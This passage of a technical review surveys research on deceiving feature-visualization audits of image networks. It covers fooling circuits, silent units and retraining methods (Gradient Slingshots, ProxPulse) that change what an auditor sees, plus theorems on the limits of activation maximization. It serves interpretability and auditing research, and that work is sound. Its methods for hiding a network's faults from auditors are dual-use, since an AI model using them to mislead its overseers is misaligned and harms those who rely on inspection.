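Limiting the activation can make the visualization harder to interpret. Borowski and colleagues tried something similar on unaltered units, stopping each search once the activation roughly matched that of the photographs that activated the unit most. The resulting images had much less color contrast than ordinary visualizations, looked no more like photographs, and hardly resembled meaningful features. Much of what makes a visualization readable seems to appear only after the activation has left the natural range, which is where silent units operate. A method designed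 for moderate activations might do better than an ordinary search stopped early.

Geirhos and colleagues reply that a deceiver who knew about the new method could easily adapt. They compare the situation to research on adversarial examples, where stopping one fixed attack is weak evidence that a defense works until it has been tested against attacks designed to defeat it. They argue this by analogy and do not build the adapted deception.

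Lowering the threshold is one way to adapt, but photographs then begin to cross it. With b = −2.5 in the example, the added term would take effect before the search reaches x₁ = 3, but it would also add 0.5 for the photograph at (2, 0.25). Geirhos and colleagues note that a threshold near the 95th percentile could also make the top activating images misleading.

A better way would be to choose an orthogonal direction that optimized images excite, even when the original output is moderate, but photographs do not. An image at (1, 2) has an original output of 1, well within the natural range, but its added term is 1 + 8 − 5 = 4. The block would then detect visualizations by their content, much as the fooling circuit's classifier does. Whether a given layer has such a direction would have to be tested, but the classifier's high accuracy makes it plausible. Stopping early therefore defends reasonably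 well against the construction as built, but only weakly against someone who expects it.

### Finding the added units

An auditor could also run a large set of photographs through the network and look for parts that never activate. Some ordinary networks contain such parts anyway. Geirhos and colleagues searched four unmodified networks for channels with zero activation across the entire ImageNet training set:

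| Network | Silent channels | Share of channels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 0.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 156 | 0.69% |
| ResNet-152 | 433 | 0.60% |
| Inception-V1 | 0 | 0% |

A few silent channels in a ResNet therefore do not indicate tampering. But the construction adds 512 silent channels to a single layer, more than three times as many as the whole unmodified ResNet-50 contains.

Visualizing channels would not help to find the silent ones. Geirhos and colleagues show visualizations of five silent and five active channels from one layer of ResNet-50, and the two groups do not obviously differ. Even in a network that nobody has manipulated, a channel that is zero on every training photograph contributes nothing to how the network classifies those photographs, yet its visualization is as rich in patterns as any other. A detailed visualization is therefore not evidence that the network uses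 the pattern it shows.

The added filters are easier to find in the architecture because a standard ResNet block has no second convolution that takes the same input and adds its result after the ReLU. Bareeva and colleagues note that such additions in general are easier to find this way.

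## Changing visualizations by retraining a standard network

Fooling circuits and silent units add parts that an auditor could find in the architecture. Retraining only changes the values of existing weights, so a retrained ResNet-50 has the same layers and connections as any other ResNet-50. Nanfack and colleagues had already retrained AlexNet, but the channels they altered also responded differently to photographs.

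Bareeva and colleagues developed a method, Gradient Slingshots, to change only the feature visualization. It changes the visualization without adding any parts to the network, although the altered units respond to photographs only approximately as before. They first posted the method in January 2024 and published the current version at NeurIPS in 2025.

### Reshaping the optimizer's route

An optimizer uses a unit's gradient only at the images it passes through. Someone who knows where the search starts can therefore redirect it by changing the unit's activation along that path and nowhere else. Most images on the path do not look like photographs.

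Let q be the numbers that the optimizer adjusts, such as Fourier coefficients, and let qₜ be the values that produce the target picture. Along the route, the altered unit should follow the function

φ(q) = C − (γ/2) ‖qₜ − q‖²

Here ‖qₜ − q‖ is the distance to the target, C is a constant and the positive number γ sets the steepness. The graph of this function is an upside-down bowl whose highest point is at the target. The function's gradient at q is γ(qₜ − q), which points straight at the target and gets smaller as the search approaches it.

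Bareeva and colleagues alter the unit's function in a small "slingshot zone" around the expected starting point, a small "landing zone" around the target, and a "tunnel" made up of every straight line between the two. Ideally, the new function equals φ inside this region and the original unit's function everywhere else.

A search usually starts from a nearly uniform gray image with faint noise, so the images along the tunnel are roughly copies of the target with increasing contrast. If the target is a photograph, the tunnel ends at a natural image, so retraining may change the unit's responses to that photograph and similar ones. This seems to have happened in the ResNet-50 test, where the target was a photograph of a Dalmatian. After retraining, the test image that most activated the "wolf spider" unit showed a Dalmatian.

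### Why the search reaches the target

With step size η, one step of gradient ascent on φ is

q_new = q + ηγ(qₜ − q)

Subtracting both sides from qₜ gives

qₜ − q_new = (1 − ηγ)(qₜ − q)

Each step therefore multiplies the distance to the target by 1 − ηγ. If the product ηγ lies between 0 and 1, the distance after n steps is

dₙ = (1 − ηγ)ⁿ d₀

where d₀ is the distance at the start. Suppose ηγ = 0.1. Each step then leaves 90 percent of the remaining distance. About 35 percent of the original distance is left after 10 steps and 12 percent after 20. After 50 steps, 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, so a search that began 200 units away is about 1 unit from the target.

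The proof also has to show that the search never leaves the altered region, because outside it the original function would take over. Rearranging the first equation gives

q_new = (1 − ηγ)q + ηγqₜ

This is a weighted average of the old point and the target, so the new point lies on the straight line between them. A search that starts in the slingshot zone stays on the line from its starting point to the target, and the tunnel contains all such lines.

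This calculation does not involve the original unit. If retraining could produce the ideal function exactly, the visualization would contain no information about what the unit detects in photographs.

### What the proof assumes

Retraining can only approximate the ideal function, which may jump at the edge of the tunnel. A network's output changes continuously with its input, so some of the change will spread to nearby images. Bareeva and colleagues cite the universal approximation theorem to argue that a large enough network can come close. The theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining a particular network will find suitable weights, so this has to be tested.

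The convergence proof makes three further assumptions:

- **The search starts in the slingshot zone.** This is realistic when the auditor uses common visualization software, which typically starts from noise with a mean of zero.
- **The step size is below 1/γ.** Whoever retrains the network chooses γ, but the auditor chooses η. Between 1/γ and 2/γ, each step overshoots the target, and above 2/γ each step would end farther away than it began.
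- **The search is plain gradient ascent.** The standard recipe violates this assumption with its random transformations.

Without random transformations, Bareeva and colleagues obtained almost perfect copies of the target on small networks. They made the "zero" unit of a handwritten-digit classifier show a cross, and the "cat" unit of a classifier for tiny color photographs show the word "FAKE". They then tested larger networks with random transformations and with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts its step sizes. The visualizations still moved toward the target but no longer copied it closely. The images were also much larger in most of these tests, so it is unclear how much of the lost precision comes from the transformations.

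They also tried MACO, a visualization method popular for transformers that restricts which aspects of the image the optimizer can change. Although the retraining had not been designed for MACO, the pictures MACO produced also matched a description of the target better than a description of what the unit detects.

There is less evidence about the starting point. In the main tests, every run started from a fresh sample of the type of noise the retraining was designed for, so these tests don't show what an auditor would see after starting from something quite different, such as a photograph.

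### Results on larger networks

Bareeva and colleagues measured how similar the visualization was to the target image using CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, and the similarity score compares the two lists. A score of 1 is a perfect match, but unrelated pictures also score well above zero, so the score before retraining is the baseline. Each score below is an average over 100 visualization runs.

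| Network | Unit | Target | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | gondola | combine harvester | 71.89 → 71.40 | 0.99 → 0.97 | 0.64 → 0.75 |
| ResNet-50 | wolf spider | Dalmatian | 76.13 → 75.13 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.53 → 0.69 |
| ViT-L/32 | broccoli | sea lions | 76.97 → 76.06 | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.50 |

On ResNet-50, the similarity rose about a third of the way from its baseline to a perfect match. The new visualization contains the Dalmatian's eyes and spotted fur and the green of its tennis ball, but not the composition of the photograph. It matches its target much less exactly than the *Mona Lisa* stored in a fooling circuit, but it would still mislead anyone checking whether the unit detects spiders.

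The result also held for other units. Bareeva and colleagues repeated the test on the first ten class units of ResNet-50, from "tench" to "ostrich". The similarity rose every time, to between 0.65 and 0.72, and no unit's AUROC changed by more than 0.01. They also found that altering the wolf spider unit had hardly changed the visualizations of nine of these ten units, but the similarity of the "hammerhead" picture to its original fell from 0.95 to 0.82.

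For ViT-L/32, a vision transformer, the similarity score did not rise at all, but other measurements show that the picture changed. Its match with a caption about sea lions on rocks rose from 0.23 to 0.29, while its match with a caption about broccoli fell from 0.28 to 0.25. The retraining replaced the broccoli with vaguely sea-lion-like figures but did not reproduce the chosen photograph.

The closest match on a large network came from a feature in a larger version of CLIP, where the similarity rose from 0.60 to 0.88. This may overstate the success somewhat, because the score was calculated with a smaller CLIP network and the two networks may represent images in similar ways. Bareeva and colleagues used this feature in a case study, which showed that retraining could hide a classifier's fault from an auditor who relied only on visualizations.

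Whether these units count as decoupled depends on the standard. Nearly all of them meet the lenient standard of class separation, since the AUROC barely changed.

These units do less well on the stricter standard of ranking photographs in the same order, as the turnover in the wolf spider unit's top 100 images showed. The CLIP feature also began to respond weakly to the target's subject, with its AUROC for photographs of that subject rising from 0.50 to 0.62. These units cannot match the original activations exactly, so they are decoupled only in the looser sense that their behavior is nearly unchanged. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on the network's internal representations needs fuller analysis.

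### The cost of controlling the picture

Retraining is meant to change a feature visualization while preserving the network's activations on photographs. Bareeva and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 repeatedly, varying the weight given to each of these aims. Some of the results appear below, in order of increasing weight on changing the visualization.

| Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Similarity to target |
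|---|---|---|
| 76.13 (original) | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 76.07 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 75.77 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 75.13 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 71.52 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 66.58 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 52.09 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| 21.97 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

The visualization's similarity to the target stays at its baseline until the network has lost about a third of a percentage point of accuracy, then jumps by the time the loss reaches one point. Losing another 3.6 points raises the similarity very little, and beyond that both accuracy and similarity fall. Bareeva and colleagues suspect that heavy retraining creates other local maxima where the search gets stuck, and that the network may need its original features to store the target.

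A one-point loss in accuracy is about 500 more errors on the validation photographs. The fooling circuit added about 200 errors and the silent units added none, even though each of those methods altered a whole layer and this retraining targeted a single unit. But for an auditor who has only the finished network, slightly low accuracy is a much weaker clue than an extra filter, because separately trained copies of the same architecture also differ a little in accuracy.

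The cost depends strongly on the size of the network. Bareeva and colleagues trained 16 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes, using four depths and four widths. (The width is the number of channels per layer.) They then made each classifier's "cat" unit show a goldfish:

| Depth | Accuracy change, narrowest networks | Accuracy change, widest networks |
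|---|---|---|
| Shallowest | −50.84 | −4.93 |
| Second | −45.01 | −3.05 |
| Third | −38.19 | −2.23 |
| Deepest | −30.47 | −2.29 |

These changes are in percentage points. The widest networks also reproduced the goldfish more closely. Plausibly, a wide network has enough spare capacity to store a picture without disturbing what it already does. Bareeva and colleagues used the same retraining settings for all 16 networks, so the narrow ones might have done better with settings tuned for them. Still, the trend gives no reason to expect larger networks to be safer from this kind of manipulation.

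How well retraining works also depends on the target image. When Bareeva and colleagues tried ten targets on the gondola unit of ResNet-18, photographs generally worked better than a plain pink image or a sketch of a dog. The best match was a bird on water whose outline resembles a gondola. The retrained network apparently builds the picture partly from features it had before retraining. The claim that someone can make a visualization show any image is therefore less well supported for retraining than for the fooling circuit.

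### ProxPulse changes the responses as well

*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) introduced another retraining method, ProxPulse, which aims to change both the feature visualizations and the top activating images of every channel in a layer. ProxPulse raises the channels' activations on a target photograph and on all images very close to it. Unlike Gradient Slingshots, it does not build a path to the target from where the search starts.

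The visualizations did change. In two layers of AlexNet, conv4 and conv5, they almost all turned into versions of one pattern, with an average CLIP similarity between channels of at least 0.98. Overall accuracy hardly moved. Nanfack and colleagues also measured how far each channel still ranked photographs in the same order, using Kendall's rank correlation:

| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Rank correlation |
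|---|---|---|
| AlexNet conv5 | 56.52 → 56.0 | 0.746 |
| AlexNet conv4 | 56.52 → 55.7 | −0.276 |
| ResNet-50, an early layer | 80.3 → 79.62 | −0.377 |

A correlation of 0.746 means that the channel still ranks two random photographs in the same order about 87 percent of the time, ignoring ties. At −0.276, it does so only about 36 percent of the time, less than the 50 percent we would get from an unrelated channel. So photographs that used to activate a conv4 channel weakly now tend to activate it more strongly than those that used to activate it most.

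ProxPulse therefore did not decouple the conv4 channels' visualizations from their behavior. The visualizations changed, but so did the channels' responses to photographs, and a good visualization method should produce a new picture when a unit's behavior changes. Nanfack and colleagues themselves say that the conv4 channels probably behave differently. The result for the early layer of ResNet-50 is even stronger evidence for the same conclusion.

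The conv5 channels are harder to judge. Nanfack and colleagues describe the change in their behavior as minor, and most of the ranking stayed the same. But the top activating images changed completely in the examples they show. This is possible because the rank correlation covers all the photographs, and the few at the top contribute very little to it. People look at those few, so a unit could look different to them even when the correlation is high.

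*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2026), the published version of the paper, reports accuracy losses below one point on networks from AlexNet to ResNet-152, so the manipulation would not be noticeable from accuracy. ProxPulse is designed to preserve the network's final outputs but does not directly constrain its internal activations, so later layers can presumably adapt to the altered channels. Visual circuits, which are diagrams of how a unit computes its response, changed much less than the visualizations.

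Bareeva and colleagues compared the two methods on their own task, in which the wolf spider unit of ResNet-50 had to show a Dalmatian:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.13 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Gradient Slingshots | 75.13 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| ProxPulse, first version | 69.03 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| ProxPulse, second version | 58.51 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

Gradient Slingshots clearly did better in this comparison, since neither version of ProxPulse moved the picture toward the Dalmatian and both lowered accuracy far more. But the Gradient Slingshots team ran the comparison and chose a task that suits their method. The task was to make the visualization of one class unit show a particular picture, whereas Nanfack and colleagues designed ProxPulse to change a whole layer of unlabeled channels at once. ProxPulse lowered accuracy by less than one point in that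 setting, so the losses of 7 and 18 points here may be partly due to the different task.

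## What the maximum of a function reveals about the rest of it

Fooling circuits, silent units and retraining all require someone to tamper with a network. Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a feature visualization can guarantee about a network that nobody has tampered with. Activation maximization looks for the input that activates a unit most, so they studied how well we can predict the values of a function in general if we know where its maximum is. They prove that for most kinds of function, knowing this location does not improve the best available guarantee on predictions elsewhere.

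### The decoder

The theory treats a unit as a function f that takes a point in [0,1]ᵈ, where d is the number of pixel values, and returns an activation scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It gives the user four things:

- x_max, the input with the highest activation
- x_min, the input with the lowest activation
- f_max and f_min, the activations at those two inputs

This is generous, because a real optimizer usually finds only a local maximum, and readers often see no minimum at all.

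A decoder is any rule that turns these four items into a prediction of f(x) for every input x. It may be a formula, another neural network or a person looking at the pictures. It may also use prior knowledge about what type of function f is, such as that f never decreases. Geirhos and colleagues measure a decoder's error at the input where its prediction is furthest off.

They ask whether a decoder is guaranteed to predict f(x) exactly, or within some error. Their least demanding question is whether it can determine if f(x) is closer to f_max or f_min.

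### Why guessing the midpoint is the safest choice

A decoder can ignore both images and use only the two activation values, predicting (f_min + f_max)/2 for every input. The true activation lies between f_min and f_max, so this guess is never wrong by more than half the range. For example, if a unit's activations run from 0 to 10, the decoder always guesses 5 and is never off by more than 5. This bound is Proposition 1 in the paper.

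Theorem 1 shows that no decoder can guarantee a smaller error, even when the user knows that f is a neural network, or that it is piecewise affine (made up of straight pieces) or monotonic (never falling, or never rising).

The proof needs two functions, f₁ and f₂, that share all four items. A decoder receives the same information in both cases, so it has to make the same prediction g for both. At any input x,

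|f₁(x) − f₂(x)| ≤ |f₁(x) − g(x)| + |g(x) − f₂(x)|

The two errors on the right add up to at least the gap on the left, so one of them is at least half the gap. If f₁ and f₂ differ by the full range at some input, the decoder is wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

Mathematicians call the problem of reconstructing an unknown object from incomplete measurements optimal recovery. *S-Procedure Relaxation* (2023) describes the field as a nonstatistical learning theory in which methods are judged by their worst case, relative to prior knowledge about the object. The best guess is the center of the smallest ball that contains every candidate fitting the measurements. *Reduced Order Modeling and Applications to Inverse State Estimation* (2026) shows that the radius of that ball is at least half the largest distance between two candidates. According to *Approximation of Functions* (2026),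 picking any candidate that fits gives at most twice the smallest possible worst-case error. The worst-case error in feature visualization therefore depends on how far apart the candidates are.

### Two functions with the same extremes

Suppose a unit takes a single number between 0 and 1 as its input. Its minimum is 0, at x = 0.2, and its maximum is 1, at x = 0.8. At least two functions fit:

| x | 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 1 |
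|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| f₂(x) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Between the listed points, both functions are straight lines. At x = 0.5, f₁ is at its minimum and f₂ is at its maximum. A decoder that predicts 0.5 there is wrong by 0.5 in both cases, and any other prediction is wrong by more than 0.5 in one of them. An easier question is whether the function's value at x = 0.5 is closer to its maximum or its minimum, but either answer is wrong for one of the two functions. Geirhos and colleagues prove Theorem 2 this way.

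Both functions are monotonic and piecewise affine. They are also very small neural networks:

f₁(x) = max(0, (x − 0.5)/0.3) − max(0, (x − 0.8)/0.3)

f₂(x) = max(0, (x − 0.2)/0.3) − max(0, (x − 0.5)/0.3)

Each needs only two hidden neurons. The construction carries over to inputs with many components, such as images.

Theorem 1 also covers trained networks, though in a limited sense. Suppose we draw x at random and label it 1 with probability f₁(x) and 0 otherwise. A network that minimizes the expected squared error on such data outputs the probability of a 1, which is f₁(x). If the labels follow f₂ instead, the best network is f₂. So both functions are ideal results of training on some data. But here we choose the data to suit the function and assume that training finds the best possible network. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training on photographs produces such pairs.

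In the example, f₁ equals 0 everywhere from 0 to 0.5, so an exact search for its minimum could return 0.4, which it could never return for f₂. Tilting both functions slightly fixes this flaw. Suppose both fall from 0.01 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 0.2, and from 1 at x = 0.8 to 0.99 at x = 1. In between, f₁ passes through 0.01 at x = 0.5 and f₂ through 0.99. Each function now has exactly one minimum, at 0.2, and one maximum, at 0.8. They differ by 0.98 at x = 0.5, so a decoder must be off by at least 0.49, instead of 0.5, for one of them. A smaller tilt brings this bound as close to 0.5 as we like.

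The tilted functions fall, rise and fall again, so they are no longer monotonic. A monotonic function on an interval can have a unique minimum and a unique maximum only at the two ends. For monotonic functions, we can put the minimum at x = 0 and the maximum at x = 1, and let one function equal 0.01 and the other 0.99 at x = 0.5. Both functions increase throughout, and the gap between them is again 0.98.

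### What a "No" in the table means

Geirhos and colleagues collect their results in a table that lists types of function and answers "Yes" or "No" to each of their three questions. A "No" has a precise meaning:

For every decoder and every function f of the given type (with a few exceptions, such as constant functions), there is another function f′ of the same type that has the same visualization as f and that the decoder gets wrong.

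The decoder is chosen first, and f′ may depend on it, so the statement doesn't mean that every decoder gets every function wrong. For any f, we can write a decoder that is perfectly right about f by answering f whenever it sees f's visualization. We also can't prove that a decoder fails at every input, because a continuous function takes its midpoint value somewhere, and guessing the midpoint is exact there. The result is still much stronger than finding a single function that causes trouble, because nearly every f has a misleading counterpart f′.

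A "Yes" means that one decoder predicts every function of that type correctly at every input. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization reveals either everything about the functions of a given type or hardly anything about any of them. That is too stark, because a type that gets a "No" can include functions that are predictable at many inputs. For example, if a monotonic function has its minimum at 0.2 and its maximum at 0.8, it must be increasing, so it equals f_min everywhere below 0.2 and f_max everywhere above 0.8. The two extremes determine its value on 40 percent of the inputs, yet monotonic functions get a "No" for all three questions because their values can vary on the other 60 percent.

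### What more knowledge about the function buys

| What the user knows about f | Smallest error that a decoder can guarantee | Can it tell which extreme f(x) is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Half the range | No |
| Neural network | Half the range | No |
| Ideal result of training on some data | Half the range | No |
| Piecewise affine | Half the range | No |
| Monotonic | Half the range | No |
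| Convex | At least a quarter of the range | No |
| Limited slope | Half the range, unless the limit is strict | Only if the limit is strict |
| Affine, two or more inputs | Half the range in the worst case | No |
| Affine, one input | Zero | Yes |
| Constant | Zero | Yes |

**Convex functions.** A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. Suppose a convex function has its minimum of 0 at x = 0.2 and its maximum of 1 at x = 1. Between those points it might rise in a straight line, or it might stay at 0 until x = 0.6 and then rise. At x = 0.6 the first function is 0.5 and the second is 0, so a decoder given only the minimum and maximum must be off by at least 0.25 on one of them. Geirhos and colleagues give this proof and comment that convexity can at best reduce the error from 0.5 to 0.25.

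The real improvement is even smaller, because the figure of one quarter depends on where the second function bends. If that function stays at 0 until x = 0.92, where the straight line has already reached 0.9, any estimate at that point is off by at least 0.45 for one of the two functions. As the bend moves closer to 1, this minimum error approaches one half. Convexity therefore barely improves the worst case, though it does help at many individual inputs. Between 0.2 and 0.6, for example, the function can't rise above the straight line, so the user knows that it is no closer to its maximum than to its minimum.

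**Functions with a limited slope.** A function is L-Lipschitz if its value never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. If the user knows L, each extreme restricts the function's values nearby. With the minimum of 0 at x = 0.2 and the maximum of 1 at x = 0.8, L must be at least 1/0.6, or about 1.67, for the function to get from one to the other. Larger values of L leave more room:

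| L | Possible values at x = 0.5 | Possible values at x = 0 | Smallest guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 0.5 only | 0 to 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3.33 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.67 | 0.5 |

The best decoder predicts the middle of the possible values at each input. At L = 3.33, twice the smallest possible slope, f₁ and f₂ both become possible, and the decoder no longer does better than guessing the midpoint of the range. In general, no decoder can guarantee an error below half the range once L times the distance between x_min and x_max is at least twice the range.

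In this theorem, the distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel value, so it is at most 1. Ordinary image networks probably exceed the limit by a wide margin. For example, if an adversarial change of 4/255 per pixel moves a unit's activation by a tenth of its range, then L is at least about 6.4 on a scale where the range is 1. The condition then holds if x_min and x_max differ by more than about 0.31 in at least one pixel, as two optimized images almost always do.

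**Affine functions.** An affine function multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results and a constant. With one input its graph is a straight line, and two points determine a line, so the decoder recovers it completely. With two inputs this no longer works. Consider

f₁(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and f₂(x₁, x₂) = 1 − x₂

on the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Both functions are 0 at the corner (0, 1) and 1 at the corner (1, 0), and neither goes below 0 or above 1. But at the corner (1, 1), f₁ is 1 and f₂ is 0. (A slight tilt removes the ties here too.)

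The paper's proof wrongly states that the decoder can recover the function exactly if the minimum is at (0, 0). The functions 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both have their only minimum at (0, 0) and their only maximum at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) they equal 0.9 and 0.1. The theorem still holds because it doesn't cover this case, but the problem is more general than the paper suggests. Whenever all the weights are nonzero, the maximizing image has a 1 at every pixel with a positive weight and a 0 at every pixel with a negative weight, and the minimizing image is the reverse. The two images therefore reveal the sign of every weight. Their activation values reveal the sum of the weights' sizes, but not how that sum is divided among the pixels.

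Fixing the image's norm during the search removes this problem. The best image is then a scaled copy of the weights, as with the filter that stored the *Mona Lisa*, and f_max and f_min determine the scale and the constant. The decoder can recover the unit exactly, however many pixels there are. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularization could help with affine functions in this way. But units in the middle and at the end of a deep network are far from affine, so this helps in few of the cases that people care about.

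### Whether one bad input matters

All these errors are measured at the worst input. A reader might not care if the prediction fails on a single input, as long as it is good for most others.

Geirhos and colleagues reply that they chose their error measure mainly for convenience, and that the equivalence of norms on finite-dimensional spaces would give similar results for average errors. That argument doesn't work as stated, because functions form an infinite-dimensional space. Two functions can differ by 1 at the tip of a narrow spike and hardly at all on average. The counterexamples still hold, though, when we average the error over inputs.

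In the first example, f₁ and f₂ differ only between 0.2 and 0.8. The gap grows evenly from 0 to 1 and then shrinks evenly back to 0, so it averages 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 over the whole interval. The decoder's average errors for the two functions add up to at least 0.3, so one of them is at least 0.15. That is much less than 0.5, which gives the objection some force. For any monotonic function with these two extremes, a decoder that predicts 0 below 0.2, 1 above 0.8 and 0.5 in between has an average error of at most 0.3, while guessing 0.5 everywhere can have an average error of almost 0.5. Knowing the locations helps here, though the worst-case measure doesn't show it.

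The objection fails for neural networks without such a restriction. Let f₃ be 0 everywhere except for a spike that reaches 1 at x = 0.8, and let f₄ be 1 everywhere except for a dip that reaches 0 at x = 0.2. If the spike and the dip are each 0.02 wide at the base, the two functions differ by 0.98 on average, so any decoder has an average error of at least 0.49 on one of them. The functions also lie on opposite sides of the midpoint for 98 percent of inputs, so any decoder is wrong about which extreme is closer for at least 49 percent of the inputs to one of them, which is barely better than chance. Both functions are piecewise affine, so small networks can compute them exactly.

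Averaging only over photographs makes no difference if the spike and the dip contain no photographs. A unit that is silent on every photograph would then have the same visualization as one that is fully active on every photograph. The few silent channels in the unmodified ResNet-50 come close to f₃, so such units occur without tampering, but nothing suggests that they are common.

### Several visualizations and other knowledge

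Readers often look at several visualizations of a unit, or at its top activating images as well. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their results extend to these cases, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest local maxima and still behave very differently close to them. This is clearly right for networks in general, since a function can have a narrow spike at each of ten points and take any other values elsewhere.

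More points do help when the user knows that the function changes slowly, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. With L = 2.5, knowing the activation at one input determines the function to within 0.25 at every input up to 0.1 away. Covering all inputs this way takes five points for a single pixel, 25 for two pixels and 5¹⁴⁴, or about 10¹⁰⁰, for a grayscale patch 12 pixels wide and 12 pixels high. Covering only photographs would take fewer points, but those points would have to lie near photographs, and feature visualizations usually do not.

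A real optimizer's final image depends on the activations and gradients along its whole path, not just on the location of the global maximum as in the idealized case, so it could in principle carry extra information. But for neural networks in general, the lemma behind the fooling circuit implies that two networks can agree on every image the optimizer passes through and still differ on photographs.

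Assuming that the simplest function is the right one does not always settle which function that is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which treats such problems as a question of whether the evidence singles out one explanation, gives an example in which a symmetry of the model exchanges the two simplest explanations, so no preference that respects the symmetry can choose between them. The same is true of f₁ and f₂, since flipping the graph of f₁ vertically and then horizontally produces the graph of f₂. A reader who prefers simplicity would probably draw a straight line from the minimum to the maximum instead, and that line would differ from both functions by 0.5 at x = 0.5.

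Readers know things about a unit that none of these classes captures, and the theorems do not rule out good predictions by someone with enough other knowledge. But those predictions may then depend mostly on that knowledge rather than on the visualization. A person who knows that a unit is the "feather" output of an accurate classifier can predict its response to a photograph of a feather without seeing any visualization, and someone who can run the network can compute the response directly.

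Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) make a similar point in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* about methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to a network's output. They prove that a broad group of these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behavior. They also find that once the user has defined a concrete task, evaluating the model many times can work better than many of the more complex methods.

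### Whether trained networks are better behaved

The most serious objection is that the theorems only establish possibilities, while users want to know what usually happens. A misleading twin f′ may exist for every unit without ever appearing in a network trained on photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, not contrived ones that training would never learn, and that each belongs to a large family of similar functions. They concede that some of these functions may be more or less likely depending on the training data. Determining how likely they are would require a detailed understanding of which networks training produces, and they leave this as an open problem.

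Their reply answers only part of the objection. It shows that networks can easily represent the counterexamples, but training may still rarely produce them. The networks that Bareeva and colleagues retrained have standard architectures, but they were trained specifically to produce misleading visualizations, so they are weak evidence about networks trained without that aim.

People who see a unit's visualizations can predict some of its responses better than chance, which is also some evidence that real units are often well behaved. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows a decoder to be right about particular functions. Geirhos and colleagues compare the situation to a "no free lunch" result, in which a reader who does better than chance on one function must do worse than chance on another. That would matter in practice only if networks contained both kinds of function in similar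 numbers, which the proof does not show. If training rarely produces the second kind, the reader will rarely do worse than chance.

This objection holds, so the theorems do not prove that visualizations of ordinary networks are usually wrong. But they do prove that maximizing the activation is not enough to make an image trustworthy, so any confidence in these visualizations has to rest on evidence about the networks that training produces. As far as Geirhos and colleagues know, a reader cannot tell in advance whether interpreting the visualization will work for a given unit. The poster by Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommends using feature visualization to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them.

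### Guarantees for the average case

An average-case guarantee for feature visualization would need to specify how often predictions based on a unit's visualization are accurate across the units that training produces. No such guarantee seems to exist yet, but researchers have proved or measured related things.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves an average-case result for a simpler problem. The task is to estimate the average output of a fully connected network with random weights over random inputs, without running the network on any of them. The algorithm starts from the mean and covariance of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, along with higher-order statistics when it needs more precision. For a network of fixed depth with n neurons per layer, and for small enough errors, it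 provably reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling does. This guarantee is an average over the random choice of weights, so the algorithm can still do badly on some networks.

This shows that an average-case theorem about neural networks is possible, but it is still far from feature visualization. The algorithm reads every weight in the network, whereas the decoder receives only two inputs and two activations. The algorithm also estimates one average rather than the response to a particular image, and the networks are untrained. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center compares its larger goal, a method that beats sampling on any trained network, to a proof by induction, with the result for random networks as part of the base case.

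Other researchers have obtained guarantees from different evidence. For example, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves bounds for neuron labels based on independently sampled images.

Researchers can also measure average accuracy without a theorem, and *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* does so for neurons in V4, an area of the visual cortex. The study scores about 200,000 rendered images on their similarity to the image that activates a neuron most and to the image that activates it least. It then fits a linear rule that predicts the neuron's modeled response from the two scores. This rule is much like the decoder in the theorems, but the study judges it by how much of the variation in response it explains across many images. The responses changed gradually with the two scores,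 so for these neurons the extremes do carry information about the images in between. The task is easier than predicting from a feature visualization for two reasons. A trained network measures the similarity, which adds a great deal of information about images, and both extreme images come from the same collection as the images for which the rule predicts responses.

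## Testing whether a network processes visualizations as it does photographs

The theorems do not establish how ordinary trained networks behave, so Geirhos and colleagues also took measurements on one. In the fooling circuit, photographs and visualizations activate the same unit through different paths. In an unaltered network, a "cat" visualization might similarly excite the "cat" unit through earlier units that hardly respond to photographs of cats. The visualization would then be a poor guide to how the network recognizes cats in photographs.

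To test whether a network processes visualizations as it does photographs, the path similarity check compares each layer's activations for a visualization with its activations for photographs of the same class.

### The procedure

1. Choose some units in the last layer. Each has a known class, so we know which photographs its visualization ought to resemble.
2. Make several visualizations of each unit. Run them and the photographs through the network, and record the activations in every layer.
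3. In each layer, measure how similar the activations are for two photographs of the same class (s), for two photographs of different classes (d), and for a visualization and a photograph of its class (v).
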